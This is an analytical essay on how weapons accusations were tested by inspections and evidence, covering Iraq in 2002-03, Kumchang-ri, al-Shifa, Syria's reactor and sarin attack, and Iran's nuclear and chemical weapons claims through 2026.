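At the end of 2002 the White House budget director had suggested a figure of $50 billion to $60 billion. In the simple model above, such an underestimate of *C* lowers the level of suspicion at which war seems worthwhile, just as bad intelligence raises the suspicion itself. Better information about the cost was available without secret intelligence. Pillar says the agencies' pre-war assessments of what would follow an invasion used almost no secret material and relied on what experts knew about Iraq's history, culture and geopolitics. The administration had not asked for those assessments either.

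## What happens when an accusation is checked on the ground?

Before the invasion, UN inspectors spent almost four months in Iraq checking American and British intelligence claims. They found no active WMD programme, but the war went ahead anyway. In 1998 the United States had bombed a suspected weapons factory in Sudan, largely because of a soil sample, but in 1999 it sent experts to inspect a North Korean tunnel that might have held a nuclear plant.

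### Sixteen weeks in Iraq

Resolution 1441 allowed inspectors to enter any site in Iraq without notice, including Saddam's palaces, and to interview anyone they chose, in Iraq or abroad. UNMOVIC, which covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which had not been inspected before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) records another 237 inspections, for nuclear activity, at 148 locations with more than 1,600 buildings. Iraq let the IAEA into every place it asked to see, without conditions or delay.

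On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that inspectors had gone inside buildings that satellites showed Iraq had put up or rebuilt since 1998 and had found no sign of nuclear work (IAEA, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*). Centrifuge experts examined the 12 types of magnet Iraq had declared and found that none could be used directly in a centrifuge bearing. Iraq's industry had also decayed, and less than a third of its old centrifuge team still worked at the successor company. ElBaradei concluded that there was "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

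Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the same meeting that his inspectors had looked for mobile biological laboratories and found food-testing vehicles, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. They had also used ground-penetrating radar at several places and found no underground weapons plants or stores. He said inspectors had far fewer problems with access than UNSCOM had in the 1990s, perhaps because of "strong outside pressure" (Blix, 2003, *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*).

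UNMOVIC did find some banned items, including a small number of empty chemical warheads and a laboratory quantity of a mustard gas ingredient. It also ruled that the Al Samoud 2, a missile Iraq had declared, exceeded the range limit, and it supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles, according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003).

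Interviews were the weakest part of the inspections. UNMOVIC asked 54 people for private interviews and only 14 agreed. The IAEA interviewed 17 people it had selected, but only two of them alone and without a tape recorder. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, said witnesses insisted on recordings because they wanted to stay alive. Neither organisation managed to interview an Iraqi scientist abroad under the new powers before the inspectors left.

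### The sites that intelligence agencies named

Inspections of sites the agencies had picked out themselves were the best test of the intelligence. By mid-January inspectors had visited 13 places that American and British agencies called "facilities of concern" and had reported no revived weapons work, according to the Associated Press' *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'*. Britain gave UNMOVIC leads on 19 sites. The Iraq Inquiry records that inspectors visited seven of these, partly examined another and surveyed one with ground-penetrating radar.

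Some tips led to discoveries. In February MI6 told Downing Street that its "strike rate" was low, but that British intelligence had produced two of UNMOVIC's three finds so far. One was a collection of pre-1991 documents about enriching uranium with lasers, hidden in a scientist's home. They did not change the IAEA's conclusions. Blix later told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence agencies gave them, and that none of it related to WMD.

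British defence intelligence reported in February that Iraq never left WMD material in one place for more than 24 hours, which could explain why the searches failed. But even if Iraq was moving its weapons, the failed searches should have reduced confidence in the intelligence. If good intelligence would lead inspectors to weapons at half the sites it named, the chance of finding none at seven sites would be only 1 in 128. If Iraq moved its weapons so often that inspectors would find them at only one site in ten, the chance would be 48 per cent. Worthless intelligence would fail every time, so even in the second case, seven failures should roughly halve the odds that the intelligence was good.

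By 18 February 2003, MI6 also knew that the source behind its September 2002 reports on accelerated production of chemical and biological agents had been lying to it for some time. According to the Iraq Inquiry, MI6 did not tell Downing Street.

Two days later Blix told Tony Blair by telephone that the intelligence he had received was "not all that compelling". Blix still tended to think Iraq was hiding weapons, but said it would be "paradoxical and absurd" to invade with 250,000 men and find very little. Blair replied that the intelligence was clear.

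### Why Washington and London discounted the results

Resolution 1441 required Iraq to cooperate "immediately, unconditionally and actively". In response to Blix's March report, Colin Powell said Iraq had not given the voluntary, active cooperation the UN demanded, according to BBC News' *Blix* (2003). Other critics on the Security Council said Iraq had acted only because it faced an imminent attack. Straw argued that Iraq had certainly once had the weapons, so without evidence of their destruction, governments had to assume they still existed. Iraq's ambassador replied with a proverb, "an empty hand has nothing to give".

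Powell and Straw had a reasonable case that Iraq had not fully complied. Blix said that measures taken three or four months after the resolution were not "immediate" cooperation. But a country that had secretly destroyed its weapons would also have failed to account for them. Other governments could therefore accept every result the inspectors reported and still find Iraq in breach.

The Iraq Inquiry later said that Blix's report of 7 March "should certainly have prompted a review" of Britain's intelligence judgements (quoted on the blog Operation Iraqi Freedom FAQ, 2025).

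### How far the estimate should have fallen

The answer depends on the weapon, because some weapons are much easier to find than others. Enriching uranium takes large plants and leaves traces. The IAEA's survey of Iraq's rivers and canals was sensitive enough to detect radioactive materials that Iraq was using legally in medicine. Old chemical shells, by contrast, could be buried almost anywhere. The table applies the formula for unsuccessful searches to four claims, using invented starting probabilities and chances of detection to show how much ease of detection matters.

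| Claim | Probability before inspections | Chance of detection by March 2003 | Probability in March | Chance of detection by June | Probability in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq has an active centrifuge programme | 50% | 70% | 23% | 90% | 9% |
| Iraq is producing chemical weapons at fixed plants | 60% | 50% | 43% | 75% | 27% |
| Iraq has mobile biological laboratories | 60% | 20% | 55% | 40% | 47% |
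| Iraq is hiding old chemical munitions | 80% | 20% | 76% | 40% | 71% |

By March, confidence in the nuclear claim, the most frightening of the four, should have fallen considerably, but one could still reasonably believe that Iraq had leftover chemical weapons. This fits what the inspectors thought. ElBaradei's organisation said it needed two to three more months to give "credible assurance" that Iraq had not revived its nuclear programme, provided that Iraq kept cooperating. Blix said verification would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* in June 2003, he said he was not surprised that American forces had found no weapons, but would not have been surprised if they had.

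More time would not have answered every question about the old weapons. In early 2003 Iraq dug up bombs that it said it had filled with biological agent and then destroyed. The excavation confirmed that Iraq had destroyed many of the bombs, but could not show how much agent it had originally made. The IAEA had a similar problem with 32 tonnes of HMX, a powerful explosive, that Iraq had moved since 1998. Iraq said it had used the HMX for civilian purposes, but nobody can measure how much went into past explosions. Blix (2003) acknowledged in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that when inspections ended, the list of items Iraq had not accounted for was as long as before.

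A government that wanted proof of complete disarmament would therefore still have been dissatisfied in the summer, although one that mainly feared an Iraqi bomb would probably have known by then whether Iraq was building one. The extra months would also have required the United States to keep an army nearby, because Iraq was cooperating under threat. But the UN planned to leave monitors in Iraq indefinitely, and they would have made it harder to restart a programme even if they had missed some old shells.

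### Could Iraq have fooled the inspectors again?

Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme from the IAEA before 1991, so distrust of a clean report was understandable. But at that time the agency mostly checked the nuclear material and sites that Iraq chose to declare. After the Gulf War the Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers. The monitoring plan it approved in resolution 715 let them inspect any site without notice or delay, take environmental samples across the country, and require regular reports on Iraq's imports and exports.

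Even with these powers, UNSCOM took until 1995 to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. Blix pointed out that Iraq had declared nearly all the weapons inspectors destroyed in the 1990s, and that for many years afterwards inspectors found no significant weapons. In June 2003 he could not tell whether Iraq had destroyed the remaining weapons or hidden them well. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that almost all of them were gone, so the lack of finds is weak evidence of how good inspectors were at discovering hidden weapons.

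The IAEA's earlier failure is therefore a poor guide to how likely it was to miss a nuclear programme in Iraq in 2003. It gives more reason for caution about other countries, because the Security Council imposed these powers on Iraq after a military defeat, and most governments have never accepted anything as intrusive.

### An empty tunnel in North Korea

In the late 1990s American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that so much soil had been removed that some thought the space could hold a reactor or a plant for separating plutonium. They also thought nearby dams and a pipeline would provide cooling water. A reactor or a separation plant would have violated the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme.

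Kenneth Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, blamed the public accusation on leaks from intelligence officials who wanted to influence policy. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, he pointed out that the country put many kinds of facilities underground, and he urged Washington to inspect the site before drawing conclusions.

North Korea said it used the site to store food and demanded $300 million for a visit, but dropped the demand in March 1999. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States agreed to help North Korea grow potatoes and continued to send food aid, which Washington insisted was purely humanitarian. NTI values the 600,000 tons of food that North Korea received after the inspection at about $300 million, so it may have received roughly what it first demanded.

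Fourteen Americans examined the site for three days in May 1999 and found a large complex of empty tunnels. The emptiness alone did not settle the matter, since the State Department's spokesman said that construction had not reached the stage where nuclear equipment would be expected (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea*, 1999). The tunnels' size and layout were stronger evidence, because the American report of June 1999, summarised by FAS, judged them unsuitable for a plutonium reactor. The report also said that digging was almost complete and that nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock. A second team found nothing changed a year later (US State Department, *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility*, 2000).

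The Nautilus Institute's *The Kumchangni Inspection and Perry's Visit to North Korea* considered whether North Korea had emptied the site before the visit. It had months to remove equipment, but it could not easily have turned a finished reactor hall back into unfinished tunnels. The visit showed that this accusation was almost certainly wrong and that bombing Kumchang-ri would have destroyed empty tunnels. It could not rule out weapons work elsewhere in the country, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

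### A factory in Sudan

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. President Clinton had ordered the attack in retaliation for al-Qaeda's bombing of two American embassies in East Africa. He said the factory was "associated with the bin Laden network" and helped produce materials for chemical weapons (Karon, 2000, *U.S. faces court action over Sudan bombing*). The attack killed one employee and wounded eleven, according to ZNetwork's strongly critical article, *The 25th anniversary of a shameful act of US state terrorism*.

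The main evidence was soil that a CIA operative had secretly collected near the factory. American officials said it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, but published hardly any details. Rouhi (1999), *Analytical credibility*, in the trade magazine Chemical & Engineering News, reported that the operative had supposedly taken the sample two months before the attack and that a laboratory had analysed it a month later.

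The soil sample incriminated the factory only if four things were true: the sample came from where the operative said it did, the laboratory identified the chemical correctly, the EMPTA came from the factory, and the factory was using it for weapons. If each was 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true was only 41 per cent. Outsiders could not check the first two, because the government repeatedly refused to let independent experts examine its evidence. The third was uncertain because the sample came from outside the factory.

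Critics also attacked the fourth. Officials had said that EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use, but the international body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty disagreed, according to a New York Times report relayed by the World Socialist Web Site (1998). A possible commercial use does not show that the factory had one, but it means officials were wrong to treat the chemical by itself as proof of weapons work.

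After the attack, the chemist Thomas Tullius took samples from 13 places at the factory, including an intact septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole site. Several laboratories found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product in them, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999). The results helped the factory's owner, Salah Idris, who was trying to clear his name, and the missiles or the weather might have destroyed some traces. But chemical traces can last for years. Human Rights Watch's *Scientific First* (1993) reports that scientists working with human rights groups found residues of sarin and mustard gas in Iraqi bomb craters four years after an attack. EMPTA is a different compound, so the comparison is only suggestive, but Tullius's results make production at al-Shifa considerably less likely.

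The alleged link with bin Laden could not show that the factory made chemical weapons. Even if he had business ties to it, it could still have been an ordinary medicine factory, and it did make medicines for people and animals. Idris denied any link to bin Laden and sued the United States over the attack.

A visit to al-Shifa before the attack might have warned bin Laden or given the owner time to remove evidence, but the United States could have covertly taken more samples from several places and sent them to separate laboratories. Resolving the mistaken suspicion about Kumchang-ri took months of negotiation and perhaps some food aid. The United States did little to test its suspicion about al-Shifa before it destroyed the factory and killed a man, and it would not show anyone its evidence.

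### How often American agencies have been wrong

These cases are too few, and too well known for their failures, to show how often such accusations are false. Studies of nuclear intelligence cover more cases. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a political science conference paper, reports that American intelligence overestimated some countries' progress towards a bomb and underestimated others'.

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2022) measures how often American intelligence agencies were right about whether countries intended to build nuclear weapons. It covers almost 200 assessments from 1957 to 1966, and close to 80 per cent of the testable ones were correct. The agencies were very inaccurate in the late 1950s and very accurate in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to learning from early mistakes.

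An archival study described on the political science site Good Authority compared American, British, and West and East German intelligence. It found that agencies underestimated weapons programmes more often than they overestimated them, and that the exaggerated view of Iraq in 2003 was an exception. Agencies were more accurate about programmes that were under international safeguards, which supports the case for inspections.

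Miller's figure of about one error in five covers every kind of assessment, including correct statements that a country did not want a bomb, so it does not measure the share of accusations that are false. For example, an agency might make 100 assessments, 25 of them about countries that do want a bomb, and get 80 right. If 18 of its 20 errors are false alarms and two are misses, it makes 41 accusations, and 44 per cent of them are false. With the same accuracy but two false alarms and 18 misses, it makes nine accusations, and 22 per cent of them are false.

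The studies also measure different things. An agency that expects a bomb in five years when it will take ten has overestimated the speed of a real programme, but it has not accused an innocent country. Researchers must also decide which countries were seeking weapons. Reasonable scholars disagree about this, so Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* repeats his analysis with another scholar's classifications. The assessments he analysed include repeated judgements about the same countries, so they are less informative than 200 independent cases would be.

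Some errors never enter the record. A programme that nobody discovered counts as a correct "no", and an innocent country that never opened its sites may remain under suspicion. The agencies do not systematically score their own estimates, as *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* points out, so they have not filled these gaps. Miller found improvement within a single decade, which is another reason not to treat any error rate as fixed. The record shows that both kinds of error are common enough to plan for, but it cannot give a reliable probability that the next accusation will be wrong.

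## Did the Iraq error weaken later accusations against Syria and Iran?

The Iraq error made American and British leaders slower to use force against Syria in 2007 and 2013, when the main accusations were true. It did not stop Israel from bombing Syria in 2007, or the United States and Israel from attacking Iran in 2025 and 2026.

The false claims about Iraq's weapons made people distrust later weapons intelligence, while the long occupation made them dislike wars in the Middle East. The occupation would probably have gone just as badly if the agencies had been right about the weapons. A government's reluctance to fight after 2003 therefore does not by itself show that anyone doubted its intelligence on weapons.

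### Syria's hidden reactor

In the spring of 2007 Israel showed American officials photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The photographs showed a nuclear reactor under construction, with tubes for control rods and fuel laid out as at Yongbyon, the North Korean reactor that makes plutonium for bombs. Syria had hidden the building's distinctive shape behind false walls and a plain roof. No power lines ran to the site, so Syria could hardly have wanted the reactor for electricity. American officials described this evidence in a press briefing in April 2008.

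The photographs of Syria's half-built reactor were much stronger evidence than Iraq's aluminium tubes, because such a reactor has few innocent explanations. Analysts could also match the photographs to satellite pictures of the same building, which made forgery less likely.

The agencies had high confidence that the building held a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme. They had found no plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, and no work on a bomb. "Low confidence" means that the evidence is thin, not that the claim is probably false. The officials at the briefing did think the plutonium was for weapons, mainly because they saw no other good use for the reactor.

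Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked Bush to bomb the building. In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), Bush writes that he refused because he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. Cheney wanted a strike. He recalls in *In My Time* (2011) that nobody raised a hand when Bush asked who agreed with the vice president. He attributes his colleagues' caution partly to the bad intelligence about Iraq's stockpiles.

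These memoirs are the most direct evidence that the Iraq error changed a decision about force. But Cheney had lost the argument, which gave him a motive to blame his colleagues' nervousness. Nobody in the room seriously doubted that the reactor existed, and his colleagues also had reasons unrelated to intelligence. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, and Robert Gates, the defence secretary, preferred diplomacy and worried about a wider war while more than 150,000 American troops were fighting in neighbouring Iraq.

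Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007 and did not admit it until 2018. It made no public case, so its credibility with foreign voters and parliaments hardly mattered. Mohamed ElBaradei, who still led the IAEA, complained that neither government had given his inspectors the information in time to check it.

Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared away the ruins and built something else on the site. Inspectors who visited in June 2008 found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli bombs, which the IAEA thought unlikely. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The American agencies had therefore been right about the reactor, and right to admit how little they knew about a weapons programme, since nobody has publicly identified a plant that could have separated the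 plutonium.

### The sarin attack near Damascus

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The American government put the death toll at 1,429, while Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee said at least 350. Blair had published the 2002 dossier in the committee's name, and the committee now wrote much more cautiously. It told David Cameron, the prime minister, that the Syrian government was "highly likely" to be responsible and that it saw no plausible alternative. It admitted that it could not explain why the government would launch such an attack at that moment.

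Cameron published the letter and asked the House of Commons to support a military response in principle. He told MPs that nobody could be completely certain who was responsible, and admitted that the Iraq episode had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. On 29 August the Commons rejected his motion by 285 votes to 272.

The vote is often described as a verdict on the intelligence, though MPs also had other reasons for opposing the motion. The motion promised a second vote before any attack, to be held after UN inspectors had reported. The opposition Labour Party proposed a version that asked for "compelling evidence" but also left open the use of force, and the Commons rejected it by 332 votes to 220. Most MPs had therefore supported one text or the other. Thirty Conservatives and nine Liberal Democrats from Cameron's coalition voted against him, and some of them cared more about the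 legal basis for a strike, or its consequences, than about who had fired the rockets.

Cameron would have won if seven MPs had switched sides. Because the margin was so narrow, Iraq very probably made the difference, but so did several other things, including Cameron's haste and Labour's tactics. It is also impossible to say how much of Iraq's effect came from the false intelligence and how much from the war.

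American opinion gives a better idea of whether people believed the accusation. In a Pew Research Center poll taken just after the British vote, about half of Americans said there was clear evidence that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons, and about a quarter said there was not. Yet 48 per cent opposed air strikes and 29 per cent supported them. Many people evidently believed the accusation but still didn't want air strikes.

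The error affected how American officials described their evidence. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told President Barack Obama that the case against Syria was strong but not a "slam dunk", according to Jeffrey Goldberg's 2016 account in The Atlantic. Clapper chose the phrase to recall George Tenet, who had reportedly used it to reassure Bush about Iraq. Obama then decided to ask Congress for authority to strike Syria. Before Congress voted, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

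On 16 September, 18 days after the British vote, UN inspectors reported "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets had delivered sarin. They had examined rocket parts, soil, and blood and urine from survivors. Their mandate did not let them say who had fired the rockets. The journalist Seymour Hersh argued that rebels might have carried out the attack, and two American weapons analysts calculated that one type of rocket could fly only about two kilometres, much less than the American government's map implied. This undermined part of the American case but did not rule out the Syrian army, which also held positions closer to the suburbs. The accusation against the Syrian government was almost certainly true. In 2018 Reuters reported that laboratory tests had linked samples from Ghouta to the government's stockpile.

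A damaged reputation weakens true accusations as much as false ones. Suppose people think an intelligence agency accuses 90 per cent of guilty governments and 10 per cent of innocent ones. An accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and should raise their suspicion from 50 to 90 per cent. If a scandal convinces them that the agency accuses 30 per cent of innocent governments, the ratio falls to 3 and the same accusation raises their suspicion only to 75 per cent. Independent evidence can make up for this, since a laboratory result with a ratio of 20 would then raise it to 98 per cent. The UN inspectors supplied such evidence that sarin had been used, but MPs still had to trust the agencies about who had used it.

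Later leaders avoided the problem by not asking legislators for approval first. In April 2017 President Donald Trump ordered a strike on a Syrian air base three days after another sarin attack. A year later the United States, Britain and France struck Syria over a chemical attack at Douma, before international inspectors had reached the scene. The British prime minister, Theresa May, did not give Parliament a vote beforehand.

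### Were Iran's documents genuine?

In 2004 American intelligence obtained Iranian documents, reportedly from a laptop, and in 2005 it showed them to the IAEA. The documents described a small project to convert uranium, tests of high explosives, and work to fit a new payload into the nose of Iran's Shahab-3 missile. Together these looked like an attempt to design a nuclear warhead. Iran called the documents forgeries but accepted that some of the information in them was accurate, saying it concerned civilian or conventional military work.

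After the Niger letters, it was reasonable to suspect forgery. Gareth Porter's *Manufactured Crisis* (2014) makes the most detailed case for it. Porter points out that the drawings show an old nose cone that Iran was already replacing, and argues that real engineers would not have designed a warhead to fit it. But military engineers often keep working on a design after another team has begun to replace it. The old nose cone is therefore some evidence of forgery, but much weaker evidence than the blunders in the Niger letters.

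The IAEA spent years looking for confirmation. In November 2011 it reported that its information was "overall, credible". More than ten governments had contributed information, though some of it may have been circular reporting. The agency also had its own evidence, including an interview with a foreign explosives expert who had worked in Iran. It concluded that Iran had run an organised programme until the end of 2003 and that some work might have continued afterwards. In its final assessment, in December 2015, it found no credible signs of weapons work after 2009 and judged that Iran had not got beyond feasibility and scientific studies.

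In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages of documents and a similar number of files on discs. The material described Project Amad, an effort around the turn of the century to build five nuclear warheads. Israel wanted harsh action against Iran, so the archive needed checking too. Inspectors later found particles of processed uranium at sites where Iran had never declared any nuclear work, evidence that neither a forger nor an informant could easily have produced. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three undeclared sites had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

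The archive was good evidence of what Iran had done around 2003, but politicians used it to make claims about the present. On the day Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, presented the archive, the White House said that Iran "has" a secret nuclear weapons programme. It later changed "has" to "had" and blamed a clerical error. Trump left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran eight days after the presentation.

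### The estimate that said the work had stopped

American agencies had already distinguished Iran's past weapons work from its current activities in a National Intelligence Estimate they completed in November 2007, under stricter analytic rules than those of 2002. They judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. They also thought Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

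A footnote defined a "nuclear weapons programme" as weapon design and *secret* work on converting and enriching uranium. That definition excluded Iran's declared enrichment plant at Natanz, which was expanding. Many readers took the estimate to mean that Iran had given up the means to make a bomb, but the agencies had said only that it had stopped designing one.

Bush writes in *Decision Points* that after the estimate he could no longer explain an attack on the nuclear sites of a country whose weapons programme, according to his own agencies, was inactive. He also wondered whether analysts had tried so hard to avoid repeating the Iraq error that they underestimated Iran. The IAEA's later findings give this theory little support, since the agency also concluded that the organised effort had ended in 2003. It did find some later work, so the estimate's word "halted" was slightly too strong.

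According to Bush, a public estimate made it politically harder to attack Iran. The Iraq error was part of the reason, because a president who had gone to war on a false estimate could hardly ignore the next one. But Bush was also fighting two wars at the time and might not have attacked Iran anyway.

### Material, weapon and decision

A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, a device built around it, and a decision to build one. Proving each of these takes different evidence. The table shows what American agencies thought about Iran in March 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, gave their annual assessment to the Senate.

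| Question | Evidence that could answer it | The agencies' judgement, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Could Iran make the material? | Inspectors' measurements, numbers of centrifuges, stocks of uranium | Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons |
| Was it building a weapon? | Explosive tests, detonators, warhead designs | No |
| Had its leaders decided to build one? | Orders, intercepted conversations, well-placed informants | Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003 |

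The concern about Iran's nuclear material rested on inspectors' measurements, not secret sources. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021, after the United States had left the nuclear agreement, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms at 60 per cent, enough for about nine bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb if Iran enriched it further. Iraq had nothing comparable in 2003, so dismissing the alarm about Iran as a repeat of Iraq meant ignoring this stockpile.

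Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and Netanyahu said Iran had taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons. CNN reported that American intelligence agencies disagreed and judged that Iran was up to three years from being able to build and deliver a bomb. When reporters reminded Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he said he did not care what she had said, and later said she was wrong. On 20 June Gabbard wrote that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish the assembly. Two days later American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites in Iran.

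Gabbard's statements in March and June are compatible, since a country can be close to having a bomb without having chosen to build one. They differed almost entirely because the first addressed whether Iran was building a weapon and the second addressed how soon it could. But the June statement helped to justify an attack that the March assessment had made harder to defend. The president attacked in 2025 after openly rejecting his agencies' judgement on whether Iran was building a weapon, whereas officials in 2002 had overstated a joint estimate that broadly supported them.

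### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Trump had said the day before that he was undecided, although he had already ordered the strikes (Ravid, 2026, *Trump to Axios*). Unlike Bush in 2002, he did not ask Congress for authority. The October estimate had helped Bush get that authority.

In March Gabbard told the Senate Intelligence Committee that there had been "no effort" since the 2025 strikes to rebuild Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, according to Common Dreams' *‘Complete Bullshit’* (2026), an article on a left-wing site that strongly opposed the war. In April Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told a House committee that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. When a congressman asked how Iran could then have been an imminent nuclear threat, Hegseth replied that it had not given up its ambitions.

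In his answer, Hegseth shifted the argument from what Iran could do to what its leaders wanted. Ambition does not make a threat imminent. Saddam also wanted to rearm one day, but he had no stockpiles of banned weapons in 2003. Even so, ambition can be a reason to worry, especially about a country that still has trained scientists and perhaps its enriched uranium, which inspectors could no longer verify after the 2025 attacks.

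Critics of the war blurred the same distinctions. Common Dreams describes Gabbard as saying that the strikes had destroyed Iran's "nuclear weapons program", but the sentence it quotes is about enrichment. It also quotes Matt Duss of the Center for International Policy, who cited the 2007 estimate as proof that the war was unnecessary. That estimate concerned whether Iran was designing a weapon, not the uranium Iran enriched 14 years later. In the Cyprus Mail (2026), the columnist Gwynne Dyer calls the evidence about Iranian nuclear weapons "purely circumstantial". This is wrong for the years before 2003, given the archive and the uranium particles, but it fairly describes the public evidence that Iran was building a weapon in 2026.

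### The chemical weapons claims of November 2026

A ceasefire in April and a framework agreement in June failed to end the conflict, and American and Iranian forces resumed fighting in July, according to Yeni Safak's *Netanyahu pushes for new Iran strikes despite Trump’s opposition*. That month Netanyahu said in a television interview that Iran "definitely" had chemical weapons. On 3 November The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had warned Washington that Iran was considering using them.

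According to the summary in Mint's *Iran could deploy chemical weapons through missiles or drones*, the Israelis said Iran was moving fast to develop ways to deliver chemical agents by missile or smuggle them into Israel and other countries. They called this more urgent than Iran's nuclear ambitions. Weapons experts told the newspaper that it was not especially hard to put a chemical warhead on a ballistic missile, but that it was hard to make the warhead spread the agent effectively over a target.

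American agencies accepted part of the claim. According to Outlook India's *Iran's Chemical Weapons Threat*, they hardly disputed that Iran was developing chemical weapons, but disagreed about whether its leaders would ever use them, particularly if nobody attacked Iran again. But "developing" can mean anything from laboratory research to filling warheads. In their published 2024 assessment, the agencies had said only that Iran probably aimed to continue research on chemical and biological agents, as IBTimes UK's *US Officials Fear Netanyahu Chemical Weapons Claim* notes.

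Many of the people who heard the Israeli briefings were unconvinced. An official from the region said the Israelis had given Gulf governments no evidence, and that those governments thought the claims "unserious". Some American officials suspected Netanyahu of trying to draw Trump back into full-scale war, and compared the briefings to 2002. On 4 November, *Iran has no chemical capability threatening Israel, defense official says* (Yehoshua, 2026) reported that an Israeli defence official had contradicted the claims.

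Israel's civil defence command had not emphasised chemical attacks in its drills either. Preparations can be more revealing than briefings, because they cost money and a government that expects a gas attack has good reason to prepare for one. The drills are only modest evidence, since Israel might have wanted to avoid a panic or expected to strike first.

Trump added to the confusion on 19 November, when he told Fox News that Iran was "looking at gases, looking at bio" because it could no longer pursue nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump says Iran looking at gas, bioweapons but downplays threat* reports that he gave no details and played down the danger. CNN had reported that week that Iran might be planning an attack in Washington with a chemical or radioactive device. The White House said there were no credible threats to the country.

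Esmaeil Baqaei, the spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry, replied by recalling Powell's 2003 speech to the Security Council. Yeni Safak quotes him as accusing Washington of following the "same fraudulent script". The comparison helps Iran because listeners remember that Powell was wrong, but it gives almost no evidence about whether Iran had chemical weapons, since a government hiding them would have made it just as eagerly.

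### Israel's own doubters

Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, said on 24 November that Iran was "in the process of developing chemical weapons" but would not say where or how far it had got. Berman reports in *Katz warns Iran developing chemical weapons* that Mossad's researchers saw no immediate need for military action, while the agency's director, a former aide to Netanyahu, was arguing for it. The army's chief of staff reportedly saw no urgency either.

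Security officials and experts told the newspaper Haaretz that Israel had known about Iran's chemical research for years, and that turning it into a usable weapon would take months or even years. According to Arab 48's summary (2026), the Israeli army had already announced attacks on this work in April. One target belonged to a pharmaceutical company. The army said the company supplied chemicals to Iran's weapons developers and that the attack had damaged Iran's ability to make chemical weapons. Katz therefore needed to explain what had changed since April, but he refused to describe the programme.

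Two arguments still gave reason to take the warning seriously. Danny Citrinowicz, an Israeli specialist on Iran, told Haaretz that Khamenei had opposed chemical weapons, and that Israel's killing of him might lead his successors to reconsider. Katz argued that Iran wanted a weapon that would restore some balance after its losses. Both arguments raise the prior odds of a programme, as Saddam's history had in 2002, but neither is evidence that Iran had the weapons.

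The accusation had also become useful in Israeli politics. Netanyahu was leading a caretaker government after an October election, and his rival Gadi Eisenkot was trying to replace him. According to Ravid, Netanyahu offered to hand over the prime minister's post in a shared government, but only after he "finishes the job" with Iran. IBTimes UK's *Trump Denies Netanyahu Green Light on Iran* reports that Netanyahu's office called accounts of what he had told Eisenkot about Iran "totally false".

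On 3 December Katz said that Iranian missiles carrying lethal gas could kill tens or even hundreds of thousands of Israelis, and cited the danger as a reason to form a unity government with Netanyahu. Senior officers accused him the next day of misusing sensitive intelligence, according to i24NEWS's *IDF officials accuse Katz of stoking panic over Iran chemical threat* (2026). They told i24NEWS that his claims did not match even the army's worst-case assessment. But the officers did not oppose another attack. Yehoshua reported the same day that Israel's security chiefs agreed on the need to act against Iran and disagreed only about when.

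In 2026 officials made their disagreements public before any attack over chemical weapons, whereas in 2002 most of the public learned about the agencies' disagreements late or in a softened form. That is an improvement, although leaks are a poor substitute for evidence that others can check, and the officers who leaked also had political opponents.

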